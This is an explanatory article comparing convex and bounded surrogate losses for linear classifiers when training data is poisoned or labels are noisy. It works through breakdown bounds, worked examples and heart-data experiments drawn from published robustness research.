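# Convex and non-convex surrogate losses for linear classification when training data has been tampered with

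## What is a surrogate loss, and what can an attacker change in the training data?

A linear classifier sorts examples into two classes. Each example is a list of numbers x, such as the readings from a heart monitor, with a label y of +1 or -1 (an irregular heartbeat or a normal one). The classifier multiplies the numbers by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and predicts the sign of w·x + b. The points where w·x + b equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if x has two numbers and a plane if it has three. The prediction depends only on which side of the boundary x lies. Papers in learning theory call this classifier a halfspace. The idea goes back to Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, and support vector machines and logistic regression, both still widely used, are methods for choosing w and b.

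That choice rests on training data, which are examples with known labels. Someone who can alter some of these examples can influence the classifier without touching the software that trains it, an attack known as data poisoning. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, describe several ways an attacker could tamper with data. Researchers have injected false messages into cars' internal networks, GPS and wheel-speed sensors can be spoofed, and hackers have broken into hospitals and medical devices. In one of their scenarios, a hospital data centre collects records from many devices, and an intruder may be able to read every record but change only those from devices with a particular security hole.

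How much harm a small amount of tampering does depends partly on the loss function, the formula that turns the classifier's performance on each training example into a number for training to minimise. The standard loss functions are convex, which makes training fast, but they don't limit the penalty for a single bad example. The non-convex alternatives limit that penalty but are harder to optimise. The question is which kind holds up better against tampering, and with what drawbacks.

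### Margins, mistakes and surrogates

Everything that follows depends on the margin value, t = y(w·x + b). If w·x + b is 3, then t is 3 when the label y is +1 and -3 when it is -1. A positive t means the prediction is correct, and a larger t means the example lies further on the correct side of the boundary. The scale of t is arbitrary, since doubling w and b doubles every t without changing any prediction.

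The 0-1 loss is 1 when t is at or below zero and 0 otherwise, so its total over the training data is the number of mistakes. An example exactly on the boundary counts as a mistake whatever its label. Minimising this total is NP-hard in general, as *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) recalls. Practitioners therefore pick another function φ(t), the surrogate loss, and look for the w and b that minimise its average over the training examples. If φ is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downward, then the average is convex in w and b too, because t is linear in them. Any local minimum of a convex average is as low as the function goes, and standard methods reach it in polynomial time.

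### The monotone loss family

Comparing convex and bounded losses fairly requires a class that holds both. Park and colleagues use the functions φ that meet four conditions:

- φ(t) is never below the 0-1 loss;
- φ(0) = 1;
- φ never increases as t grows;
- as t grows without limit, φ(t) tends to some number less than 1.

We call this the monotone loss family. Zhang's lecture-notes chapter *Convex Relexation of ERM* defines a "convex surrogate" by convexity and the first three conditions, so the family is roughly the textbook one without the convexity requirement. It includes the 0-1 loss, and every other member is at least as large everywhere.

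If a surrogate loss is never below the 0-1 loss, its total over the training examples is an upper bound on the number the classifier gets wrong. For example, if the total over 1,000 examples is 12.6, the classifier misclassifies at most 12 of them. This bound applies to the training data the learner sees, including any tampered examples. If an attacker replaced k examples, the classifier may also misclassify the k originals, so the bound for the clean data is k higher. A high total doesn't show whether the classifier makes many mistakes or few, because a few examples far on the wrong side may account for nearly all of it.

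The value at zero fixes the scale. A classifier with all weights at zero has t = 0 on every example, so its average loss is 1 under every member of the family, and the minimum is never above 1. Monotonicity means that moving an example further onto its correct side never raises its loss. Some familiar losses lack this property, such as the squared loss (1 - t)², which rises again once t passes 1 and so penalises examples that are correct by a larger margin. The condition on the limit excludes the constant function φ = 1, which satisfies the other three conditions but gives every classifier the same loss.

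Convexity and a ceiling on the penalty cannot go together in this family. The argument takes two lines:

1. Since the limit is below 1, some T > 0 has φ(T) < 1 = φ(0), so the curve falls between 0 and T with average slope -(1 - φ(T))/T.
2. A convex curve is at least as steep to the left of that stretch, so for every t < 0, φ(t) ≥ 1 + |t|(1 - φ(T))/T, which grows without limit as t falls.

For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - t), taking T = 1 makes the bound 1 + |t| exact. The penalty for every convex loss in the family therefore grows at least in proportion to how far an example lies on the wrong side. An attacker who can place an example anywhere can make that distance as large as they like.

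The table lists the losses most important to this debate. Its fifth column gives the penalty for an example at t = -5, far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

| Loss | Formula | Convex? | Cap on the penalty | Value at t = -5 | In the monotone family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 - t) | yes | none | 6 | yes |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 - t)² | yes | none | 36 | yes |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(-t)) / log 2 | yes | none | 7.2 | yes, as scaled here |
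| Exponential | exp(-t) | yes | none | 148 | yes |
| Ramp | min(2, max(0, 1 - t)) | no | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 2 / (1 + exp(t/σ)) | no | 2 | 1.99 (σ = 1) | yes, as scaled here |
| Unhinged | 1 - t | yes | none | 6 | no |

The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, uses the exponential loss. The ramp loss, or truncated hinge loss, is the hinge loss capped at 2. It equals the hinge loss when t is at least -1 and stays at 2 when t is lower, so an example at t = -5 has the same loss as one at t = -5,000.

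Two of the formulas carry a factor that papers often leave out. The plain logistic loss log(1 + exp(-t)) equals log 2, about 0.69, at t = 0, and it stays below 1 for mistakes with t above about -0.54. In that form it breaks the first two conditions, although Zhang lists it among the examples of a convex surrogate. Dividing by log 2 repairs it. The plain sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(t/σ)) runs from 1 down to 0 and equals one half at t = 0, so it needs doubling, which also doubles its cap. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, write the doubled version as 1 - tanh(kt), which is the same function with k = 1/(2σ). Multiplying a loss by a positive constant leaves the best w and b where they were, so the repair costs nothing. (If the training objective also contains a penalty on the size of w, the balance between the two terms shifts and needs resetting.)

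The width σ of the sigmoid loss is meaningful only once the length of w is fixed, because halving σ has the same effect as doubling w and b. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) fixes w at length 1 for its version of this loss. With the length fixed, a smaller σ makes the curve steeper and closer to the 0-1 step.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) name and study the unhinged loss in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. It is the hinge loss without the floor at zero. It equals 1 at t = 0 and never increases, but it is negative when t is greater than 1, so it falls outside the family. Like the hinge loss, it has no limit on the penalty for a bad mistake, but it also has no limit on the credit for a clear success, which changes how it behaves under label noise.

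### What the attacker can change

Each robustness theorem assumes a particular kind of corruption, and a loss that withstands one kind may fail under another. Random label flips, Massart noise and adversarial label noise change only the labels, while malicious noise and the bounded feature attack change inputs as well.

**Random label flips** change each label independently with the same probability ρ, which is less than one half. No attacker chooses which labels flip, so this is closer to careless labelling than to an attack. If an input x had label +1 with probability p before the flips, it has label +1 with probability (1 - 2ρ)p + ρ afterwards. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, that gives 0.74. The probability moves towards one half but never crosses it, so the more likely label at each input stays the same. A slightly more general version lets the flip rate differ between positive and negative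 examples.

Under **Massart noise**, the flip rate may vary from input to input in a way unknown to the learner, but it never exceeds some ρ below one half. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give an equivalent description in which an adversary controls the label with probability ρ and may flip it or leave it alone. Random flips are the case in which the adversary always flips. In that case, the learner knows what the noise does on average to every label and can choose a loss to suit. It lacks that knowledge under Massart noise, even though the adversary's option to leave labels alone can only lower the number of wrong ones.

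Under **adversarial label noise**, the adversary chooses which labels to flip, up to some fraction of the total, and can concentrate the flips in one region. Every label there may be wrong, which cannot happen under Massart noise because each input keeps its correct label more often than not. Theory papers also call this the agnostic setting, since the mathematics is the same whether an attacker flipped the labels or the data never fitted a linear rule. A learner's error is compared with opt, the error rate of the best linear classifier on the corrupted distribution. If a linear classifier fitted the clean data perfectly and the adversary flipped 5% of the labels, opt is at most 5%. Some results measure error against the corrupted labels and others against the clean ones, but for any classifier the two differ by at most the fraction of flipped labels.

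**Malicious noise.** Independently for each training example, with probability ρ, an adversary replaces the example with any input and label it likes. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the adversary sees the examples drawn so far but not later ones, and cannot choose which examples to replace. It can therefore add bad examples but cannot remove particular good ones. This means malicious noise is not strictly stronger than adversarial label noise, whose adversary chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels. Malicious noise ranks higher here because its adversary can choose any input, which allows an example at t = -5,000.

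Nasty noise combines the two powers. The adversary sees the whole clean data set and then chooses which examples to replace, though coin tosses still determine how many. For deterministic classifiers, and under mild conditions, the lowest error that any method can guarantee, whatever loss it uses, is ρ/(1 - ρ) under malicious noise and 2ρ under nasty noise, or about 11% and 20% at a noise rate of 10%. Blanc and colleagues also show that if a fast algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise, apart from a loss of accuracy comparable to ρ. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that fast algorithms can tolerate may be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Both results concern the best available algorithm for a learning problem, which need not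 minimise a surrogate loss.

**Bounded feature attack.** Park and colleagues replace the coin with two fixed budgets. The attacker may tamper with up to α⁺ positive and α⁻ negative examples, knows the learning algorithm and all of the data, and has unlimited computing power. The learner does not know the budgets. The budgets are separate because an attacker might prefer to concentrate on one class, whereas malicious noise affects both at the same rate. They point out that this attack covers both malicious noise and label flips. It covers malicious noise only if the budgets are as large as the number of heads the coin produces. It covers label flips because the attacker can give a positive example the features of a negative one, which leaves a negative-looking point with a positive label. Their formal definition also allows the attacker to change the label itself, since it only counts the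 new examples in each class, and a positive example relabelled as negative is one new negative.

The noise models describe a distribution, so their guarantees are about error rates on average or with high probability. A guarantee against the bounded feature attack must hold for every data set of a given size and every change within the attacker's budget, so a single contrived data set can refute it. This makes negative results easier to obtain, but they are weaker evidence about typical data.

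### Why calibration does not settle the matter

Statisticians test whether a surrogate is a sound replacement for the 0-1 loss by checking whether it is classification-calibrated. A loss is classification-calibrated if, at any input where one label is more likely than the other, restricting the score to the wrong sign always raises the lowest expected loss. Suppose an input has label +1 with probability 0.7, and let a be the classifier's score. The expected hinge loss for a score between -1 and 1 is 0.7(1 - a) + 0.3(1 + a), or 1 - 0.4a. The minimum is 0.6, at a = 1. If a must be at or below zero, the minimum rises to 1, so the hinge loss meets the condition at this input. The same calculation works for any probability other than one half.

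Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a derivative at t = 0 and that derivative is negative. Some convex losses in the monotone family fail this condition. One example from their paper equals exp(-2t) for negative t and exp(-t) for positive t. It meets all four of the family's conditions, but it has a kink at zero, and whenever the probability of a positive label lies between one third and two thirds, the best score is 0, which favours neither label. The convex losses in the table are all calibrated, although the unhinged loss requires bounded scores because its expected value otherwise has no minimum. The sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which matches the hinge for scores between -1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, are also calibrated, so calibration does not distinguish the convex losses from the bounded ones.

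The guarantee behind the test also has a condition that linear classifiers rarely meet. Bartlett and colleagues show that if a loss is calibrated, driving the expected surrogate loss to its lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest possible value. Both minimums are over all measurable functions, in effect every rule that could choose its score at each input separately. A linear classifier uses the same w and b for all inputs, so it has to accept worse scores at some inputs to get better scores at others. The surrogate loss, with its growing penalties, determines how much the worse scores count against the better ones. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that calibration is relevant only when the best possible rule is itself linear.

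Even that is not enough once labels are noisy. Suppose a linear rule fits the clean data perfectly, with a gap between the classes, and 20% of labels then flip at random. The same linear rule is still best. On the clean data, any score of 1 or more on the correct side has zero hinge loss, so a linear classifier can reach the optimum just by lengthening w. After the flips, the expected hinge loss at a positive input with score a is 1 - 0.6a up to a = 1 and 0.2(1 + a) beyond it. The optimum is now a score of exactly 1 at every positive input and exactly -1 at every negative one. But the size of w·x + b grows with distance from the boundary, so no linear function reaches the optimum if the inputs lie at varying distances, and the guarantee no longer applies. van Rooyen and colleagues show that every calibrated loss is immune to random flips when the classifier is unrestricted, so any vulnerability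 here comes from combining a convex loss with a linear rule.

The guarantee we want instead is H-consistency, where H is the restricted class of rules, such as the linear ones. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) defines a surrogate loss as H-consistent if approaching the lowest surrogate loss within H also means approaching the lowest error within H. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that were H-consistent, but not consistent in the older sense, did significantly better than a loss that was consistent in the older sense. H-consistency is hard to prove for a given loss, so researchers have often studied a condition that applies at one input at a time.

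## How many altered examples does it take to break each kind of loss?

Consistency describes how a loss behaves as clean data accumulates, whereas an attacker alters a fixed training set. Twenty examples, each described by a single number, are enough to show how differently the hinge loss and the ramp loss respond.

Suppose a training set has ten positive examples at x = -1 and ten negative ones at x = +1. The rule w = -1, b = 0 gives every example a margin value of 1, so the total hinge loss is zero. An attacker then moves one positive example to x = 39 and keeps its label. Under the same rule, this example has t = -39 and a loss of 40. The other nineteen still have zero loss, so the total is 40.

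The rule that minimises the hinge loss on the tampered data is w = 1/19, b = -20/19. Its boundary lies at x = 20, halfway between the negatives and the moved example, and it predicts -1 for everything to the left. The negatives and the moved example have zero loss. Each of the nine positives still at x = -1 has t = -21/19 and a loss of 40/19, for a total of 360/19, or about 18.9. That is less than half the clean rule's total, yet the new rule misclassifies all ten original positives.

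The outcome is determined by how far away the moved example is. If it is at x = M, the clean rule has a total hinge loss of M + 1, while a rule fitted to the moved example in the same way has a total of 18(M + 1)/(M - 1).

| Position of the moved example | Hinge total, clean rule | Hinge total, fitted rule | Ramp total, clean rule | Ramp total, fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 27 | 2 | 18 |
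| 19 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 39 | 40 | 18.9 | 2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 18.04 | 2 | 18 |

The hinge learner keeps the clean rule until the moved example passes x = 19 and then switches to another rule. Under the ramp loss, the clean rule's one mistake adds 2 to its total wherever the moved example lies. No other rule has a lower total ramp loss, so a learner that finds the global minimum keeps the clean rule.

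### Why a cap limits the damage

The example extends to any loss in the monotone family whose penalty is capped at *d*. Suppose some linear classifier has zero loss on the clean data, and the attacker replaces *a* examples.

1. On the tampered data, that classifier still has zero loss on the untouched examples and at most d on each altered one, so its total is at most d·a.
2. The global minimiser's total is no higher, so it is also at most d·a.
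3. Every mistake costs at least 1, so the minimiser makes at most d·a mistakes on the tampered data.
4. Counting the a originals that the attacker removed, it makes at most (d + 1)·a mistakes on the original data.

Step 1 requires a finite cap d on the loss. The hinge loss has no such cap, so the argument gives no bound for it. Step 3 requires that the loss never fall below the 0-1 loss, so the bound covers the doubled sigmoid loss but not the plain sigmoid loss.

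For the 0-1 loss, d is 1 and the bound is 2a. For the ramp loss, d is 2 and the bound is 3a. If an attacker alters 20 of 1,000 examples, the learner makes at most 40 mistakes on the original data with the 0-1 loss and at most 60 with the ramp loss, however far away the altered examples lie. The doubled sigmoid loss also has a cap of 2. It never reaches zero, but if a linear classifier separates the clean data, scaling up w and b brings the total loss on that data as close to zero as one likes. The 3a bound therefore holds for a learner that gets close enough to the lowest possible total. If the best clean total is L, above zero, the same steps give a bound of L + (d + 1)·a.

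The factor of 2 for the 0-1 loss is tight, since it matches the limit of twice the noise rate for fixed rules under nasty noise. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) recalls the proof. Two candidate rules disagree at a single input, which makes up a share 2η of the data. An adversary who can corrupt a share η of the sample can make half the labels there positive and half negative, whichever rule is true. A fixed rule has to pick one label for that input and may be wrong on all of it, which gives an error of 2η.

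Blanc proves that the best achievable error for a method that must work for every distribution of inputs falls to 1.5η if the rule can be randomised, meaning that it predicts +1 with some probability at each input. This improvement isn't available for a linear classifier, or even for a random choice among several. The method mixes majority votes of up to seven rules and repeatedly calls a routine that minimises the number of mistakes, a problem that is NP-hard for linear classifiers.

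### Half of one class breaks every loss

The (d + 1)·a bound counts mistakes over the whole data set, so it can be small even when a classifier gets every example of a small class wrong. For example, a heart monitor that never reports an arrhythmia makes few mistakes if arrhythmias are rare. Park and colleagues therefore score a method by its error rate on the class where it does worse. They consider every clean data set of a given size that some linear classifier fits perfectly, and every bounded feature attack within the budgets α⁺ and α⁻. For each pair of data set and attack, they train on the tampered data, then compute the share of the original positives and the share of the original negatives that the resulting classifier gets wrong. The larger share is the score for that pair, and the resilience metric is the highest score over all pairs.

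Here, a method is "broken" if its metric is 1, which means that some attack on some data set makes it misclassify an entire class. If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, only one of them has to misclassify the class for the method to count as broken.

Their first theorem shows that an attacker who can alter half of the positives, or half of the negatives, can break linear classification with any loss in the monotone family. Suppose a training set has 25 positives at x = -1, 25 positives at x = +1 and some negatives at x = 0. All 50 positives could originally have been at -1, or all 50 at +1, with the attacker moving 25 in either case. A linear classifier that gets the negatives right must get at least one of the two positive groups wrong, because its score changes in only one direction as x grows. One of the two possible clean data sets has all its positives at that group's location,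 so the classifier gets every positive in that data set wrong. This argument applies to any method that returns a single linear classifier, whether or not it minimises a loss.

Park and colleagues prove the theorem differently, but their proof has a gap. They separate losses that become constant when t is sufficiently negative, such as the ramp loss, from all others, and they treat the others as growing without limit. The sigmoid loss is a counterexample because it keeps rising as t falls but stays below a fixed bound.

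A classifier can have a lower loss than its limiting value, so comparing limiting values, with 2 for every mistake and 0 for every correct prediction, does not fill the gap by itself. Suppose ten positives lie far to the left, one negative lies at zero, and ten moved positives lie just to its right. The limiting value for a rule that misclassifies only the moved positives is 20. But a rule whose boundary almost touches the negative has a loss of about 1 on the negative and on each moved positive, for a total near 11. The theorem still holds because the attacker can choose the symmetrical arrangement of the previous paragraph, which requires no comparison of losses.

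### One altered example breaks any convex loss

For convex losses, the limit is far lower than one half. Park and colleagues prove that one altered example, in either class, is enough to break any convex loss in the family, however large the training set is. Their data set is arranged like the opening example, with each class at a single point except for one positive, which is moved beyond the negatives.

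Their proof fixes a classifier that gets both original classes right and moves the altered example away until its loss exceeds the total loss of some other classifier. But training can choose a w closer to zero. With w = -1/100 and b = 0, the example at x = 39 has t = -0.39 and a hinge loss of only 1.39. Since the best w changes as the example moves, the loss on that example need not grow without limit.

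Comparing the total loss with N, the number of training examples, fixes the argument. The classifier with all weights at zero has a total loss of N, so the minimiser's total is at most N. Suppose a classifier labels both original groups correctly, with margins p > 0 for the positives at -1 and q > 0 for the negatives at +1, and the moved positive is at x = M.

1. The moved example has a margin value of -(M - 1)p/2 - (M + 1)q/2, which is at most -(M - 1)(p + q)/2.
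2. By the slope argument for convex losses in the previous section, its loss is at least 1 + k(M - 1)(p + q)/2 for some fixed k > 0.
3. A convex curve never falls below its tangent at zero. If that tangent has slope -s, each untouched example has a loss of at least 1 - s(p + q).
4. The total is therefore more than N + (p + q)(k(M - 1)/2 - sN), which exceeds N once M is above 1 + 2sN/k.

Beyond that distance, every classifier that gets both groups right has a higher total loss than the all-zero one, so the minimiser must misclassify a whole class. For the hinge loss, k and s are both 1, so with twenty examples the argument guarantees a break beyond x = 41. The exact calculation put the switch at 19, so the bound is loose, but it also covers the logistic and exponential losses. The distance needed in this bound is proportional to N, while the number of altered examples stays at one.

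### The 0-1 loss and the majority constraint

Minimising the 0-1 loss withstands one altered example easily, but it can still fail before the attacker controls half of a class. Writing N⁺ and N⁻ for the numbers of positives and negatives, Park and colleagues give four conditions, any one of which breaks it:

- α⁺ is at least half of N⁺;
- α⁻ is at least half of N⁻;
- α⁺ + α⁻ is at least N⁺;
- α⁺ + α⁻ is at least N⁻.

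The last two matter when one class is small. Suppose there are 75 positives and 25 negatives, and an attacker alters 15 positives and 10 negatives. The total of 25 altered examples equals the number of negatives, which is enough to break the loss, even though the attacker altered only a fifth of the positives and two fifths of the negatives.

The four conditions are sufficient to break the 0-1 loss, but not necessary. Applying the earlier derivation to one class at a time gives the exact limit. The minimiser makes at most α⁺ + α⁻ mistakes on the tampered data. Even if all of them fall on positives, and it also misclassifies every positive the attacker removed, it gets at most 2α⁺ + α⁻ of the original positives wrong. So it cannot misclassify every positive if 2α⁺ + α⁻ is less than N⁺, or every negative if α⁺ + 2α⁻ is less than N⁻.

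When one of these inequalities fails, an attacker can use the stacked data set. Suppose 50 positives are at -1 and 50 negatives are at +1, and the attacker moves 17 positives far to the right and 17 negatives far to the left. Any rule that classifies both original groups correctly now makes 34 mistakes. A rule that predicts +1 only at the far right makes 33, on the positives still at -1, so it beats those rules even though it misclassifies all 50 original positives. The attacker therefore needs to move only 17 examples in each class, about a third, rather than the 25 we would have expected from the four conditions.

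Park and colleagues raise the fraction of altered examples needed to break the learner from a third to a half by restricting which classifiers it may choose. Under their majority constraint, a classifier must correctly classify more than half of the positives and more than half of the negatives in the tampered data. The learner picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes among those that meet this constraint.

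If the attacker has altered less than half of each class, the rule that fitted the clean data always qualifies, because it still classifies every unaltered example correctly. Any other qualifying rule misclassifies less than half of the positives in the tampered data. The attacker removed less than half of the original positives, so even if the rule misclassifies all of those too, it still gets at least one original positive right. The same holds for the negatives. The method therefore breaks only when the attacker alters half of a class, which is the limit for every linear classifier.

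This part of the proof does not depend on the loss, so a learner that minimised the hinge loss under the same constraint would also classify at least one example of each class correctly. However, the constraint is not convex, so adding it removes the main reason for using the hinge loss.

Keeping one example correct is a very low standard, and a second theorem says how bad things can get short of it. Under the majority constraint, the number of original positives misclassified is at most the smaller of 2α⁺ + α⁻ and α⁺ + (N⁺ - 1)/2. The bound for negatives is the same with the signs swapped. Dividing each by the size of its class and taking the larger gives the bound on the resilience metric, and Park and colleagues show that some data set attains it. (When a class has an even number of examples, the second expression is half a mistake too high.)

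With 50 positives and 50 negatives, and 10 altered in each class, the first expression is 30 and the second is 34.5, so the bound is 30/50, or 0.6. The learner may misclassify up to 60% of one class, which is worse than tossing a coin for that class, although the (d + 1)·a bound still guarantees at most 40 mistakes among all 100 originals. Plain 0-1 minimisation has the same bound here, so the majority constraint doesn't improve it. The constraint begins to help at 13 alterations in each class. At 20 in each class, the constrained learner misclassifies at most 44 of the 50 examples in either class, while the plain one may misclassify all 50.

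The ramp loss can be compared on the same scale, although Park and colleagues do not analyse it separately. With a cap of 2, the classwise derivation shows that the positives are safe as long as 3α⁺ + 2α⁻ is less than N⁺. The attack with 17 examples in each class also works on the ramp loss if the moved examples are far enough out, because both totals double. The table gives the resulting numbers for 50 positives and 50 negatives when the attacker alters the same number of each.

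| What the learner minimises | Altered per class that cannot break any data set | Altered per class that breaks some data set |
|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss in the family | 0 | 1 |
| Ramp loss | 9 | 17 |
| 0-1 loss | 16 | 17 |
| 0-1 loss with the majority constraint | 24 | 25 |

These arguments don't settle whether 10 to 16 altered examples per class can ever break the ramp loss. Some of the difference from the 0-1 loss may come from looseness in the derivation. But a real difference is possible, since the ramp loss can be 2 for the clean rule on each altered example and only a little over 1 for a competing rule on each mistake near the boundary.

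### Tests on synthetic and heart data

Park and colleagues tested a support vector machine, plain 0-1 minimisation and 0-1 minimisation with the majority constraint against two attacks. They dropped the support vector machine's usual penalty on the size of w so that all three methods would minimise only a loss. The point attack moves one example very far along the line from its own class's mean towards the other class's mean. The overlap attack places examples of one class on top of examples of the other.

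The synthetic test used 20 positives and 80 negatives drawn from two Gaussian distributions. Without an attack, all three methods classified every example correctly. After the point attack, the support vector machine misclassified all 20 positives, while the other two methods were unaffected. An overlap attack with 24 negatives then defeated plain 0-1 minimisation as well, because when 24 negatives lie among 20 positives, labelling the whole region negative causes 20 mistakes and labelling it positive causes 24. The majority constraint rules out labelling the whole region negative, and the constrained learner still classified some of the positives correctly.

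The second data set came from a public collection of electrocardiogram records, with 37 positives and 49 negatives. These examples were a fifth of the training data, because the mixed integer program that minimises the 0-1 loss could not handle more. The table shows the larger of the two class error rates on the original training examples.

| Attack | Altered positives and negatives | Support vector machine | 0-1 loss | 0-1 loss with majority constraint |
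|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Point attack | 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Overlap attack | 16 and 21 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5946 |

The figure 0.027 is 1 of 37 positives, and 0.5946 is 22 of 37. The overlap attack altered about 43% of each class, slightly less than the half that would defeat any linear classifier. It also altered 37 examples, the same as the number of positives, so it only just meets the third of the four conditions for breaking the 0-1 loss.

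With the majority constraint, 22 of the 37 positives were misclassified, fewer than the 34 the theorem allows. But the attack chose its examples at random, repeating the draw until the damage was severe enough, and a more careful attacker might have caused more errors. The result therefore doesn't mean that the method is safer on heart data than on contrived data.

All these error rates are for the training examples before the attacker altered any of them, and the rates for new patients might differ. The heart test used features 40 to 99 of the data set, or about 60 features for only 86 examples. A linear classifier can often fit even random labels under these conditions, so zero training error is weak evidence that the clean rule would detect arrhythmias in new patients. The test does confirm the mechanism, because one distant example took the support vector machine from no errors in the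 training set to missing a whole class, while the same example led to only one mistake with the 0-1 loss.

That attack requires far less information than the formal definition grants. The attacker needs to know only the two class means and be able to submit a very large value. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) similarly proves, for a different attack goal, that an attacker who knows no individual clean example can use one poisoned example to plant a backdoor in a linear classifier, making it err on inputs that carry a trigger.

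### Does the result depend on contrived data?

The stacked data sets in these proofs are unlike any collected in practice. A loss fails the resilience metric if even one such data set exists, so the metric alone doesn't show whether a convex loss is fragile on ordinary data. Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018) prove a stronger result in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*. They show that one altered example can turn the weight vector w by at least 90 degrees from its correct direction if the loss is continuous, decreasing and unbounded above, and tends to zero as the margin grows. Their theorem fixes the clean sample first and lets the attacker choose only the altered example, so it doesn't rely on an especially fragile data set.

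They chose the angle because the usual breakdown point, the smallest share of altered data that can push an estimate to infinity, works for regression but not for classification. A classifier's predictions don't depend on the length of w, and an extreme example does not make w long. In the opening example, w went from -1 to 1/19. The damage came from the change of sign, which a test for very large weights would have missed.

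The paper describes the effect of a single distant example as a constraint. As the example moves away, the loss grows without limit for any fixed w that puts it on the wrong side, so the learner ends up choosing the best w among those that don't. The clean data still influence that choice, but only within the half of the possible directions that the distant example leaves. If the attacker places a positive example far out in exactly the opposite direction to the correct w, every remaining choice is at least 90 degrees off. The theorem allows for a penalty on the size of w, which doesn't help because it can shorten w but treats w and -w alike.

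Zhao and colleagues simulated the effect of one outlier on ordinary overlapping data. They drew 100 examples per class from two Gaussian distributions centred at (1, 0) and (-1, 0), for which the best possible classifier has an error of about 16%. They then replaced one of the 200 examples, a positive one, with an outlier near (-240, 0) and trained three convex methods. The error rates rose to 45% for AdaBoost, 45% for logistic regression and 44.5% for the support vector machine, which is little better than guessing. In each case, w pointed more than 90 degrees away from the correct direction.

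The same paper covers the bounded losses that Park and colleagues leave out, including the sigmoid and the truncated hinge. It compares the lowest possible average loss on the n clean examples with the lowest average loss among classifiers whose w is at least 90 degrees off. If the second exceeds the first by more than g, then breaking a loss with cap C takes at least ng/(4C) altered examples. For the plain sigmoid loss, C is 1, so with 1,000 examples and a gap of 0.2, the attacker would need to alter at least 50. Under mild conditions the gap settles at a positive value as the sample grows, so the number of altered examples required grows in proportion to n, whereas it stays at one for a loss without a cap.

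Neither this bound nor (d + 1)·a implies that a lower cap is always better. Zhao and colleagues warn that a loss with a low cap may also separate good directions from bad ones by a smaller gap. Halving a loss halves both the cap and the gap, so it takes just as many altered examples to break. The derivation of (d + 1)·a avoids this problem by requiring every mistake to have a loss of at least 1, but the result can be loose when the best total loss on the clean data is well above zero.

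The angle and the resilience metric can also give different results for the same attack. An attacker who places many negatives among a few positives may leave w pointing roughly the right way but shift b so far that the classifier labels everything negative. That classifier passes the angular test but fails the classwise test. The classwise test is the better guide for a medical detector, so a large angular bound for the sigmoid loss does not mean that a small class is protected.

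There are sharper results for particular methods. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) calculates the exact breakdown point of the weights in a robust support vector machine related to the ramp loss. The result depends on how two parameters are set, and with other settings the method breaks down sooner. The paper uses the standard breakdown point, which measures when the weights can grow without limit, not when the classifier turns the wrong way.

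All the guarantees for bounded losses in this section concern the global minimum. A bounded loss may have many local minima, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how many altered examples it takes to break one. In the opening example, a learner that starts from the hinge solution has nine positives at t = -21/19, where the ramp loss is flat. Small changes to w and b do not lower their loss, so a method that only follows the slope downhill stays at a total of 18 and never reaches the clean rule's total of 2.

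## How much error can label noise cause when the loss is convex?

The attacks in the previous section moved an example a long way. An adversary who can change only labels has to leave every input where it is. This restriction gives a convex loss only weak protection, because the penalty for a mistake grows with distance from the boundary, and the mislabelled examples may already lie much further from it than the ordinary ones. The results below allow any distribution of inputs, so they leave open how convex losses perform on better-behaved distributions, such as Gaussians.

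### Mislabelled examples far from the boundary

Ben-David and colleagues measure the damage with what they call the misclassification error guarantee, which depends on a loss φ and a small number ν. It covers every distribution on which some linear classifier has an error rate of at most ν. For each distribution, they take the linear classifier that minimises the average of φ, and the guarantee is the highest error rate among these classifiers. A lower guarantee is better, and no loss can do better than ν.

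For every convex loss and every ν above zero, the best guarantee is that the error is at most 100%. The proof needs only one feature. Suppose 90% of examples have correct labels, with the positives at x = 0.1 and the negatives at x = -0.1. The other 10% have wrong labels, half of them at x = -1 with label +1 and half at x = 1 with label -1. Any positive w with b = 0 matches 90% of these labels.

Under such a rule, the correct examples have t = 0.1w and the mislabelled ones have t = -w. For w between -1 and 10, the average hinge loss is 0.9(1 - 0.1w) + 0.1(1 + w), or 1 + 0.01w. This rises with w, so minimizing it gives w = -1, where the average loss is 0.99 and the classifier gets 90% of the labels wrong. The correct examples first reach zero loss at w = 10, but there the mislabelled ones alone bring the average to 1.1.

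The result for the hinge loss holds for any convex loss that slopes downwards at zero. When w is close to zero, every t is close to zero, so the loss has nearly the same slope for every example. Raising w by a small amount δ raises t by 0.1δ for 90% of the examples and lowers it by δ for the other 10%, so the average t falls by 0.01δ. The average loss therefore rises, and by convexity its minimum must lie at a negative w.

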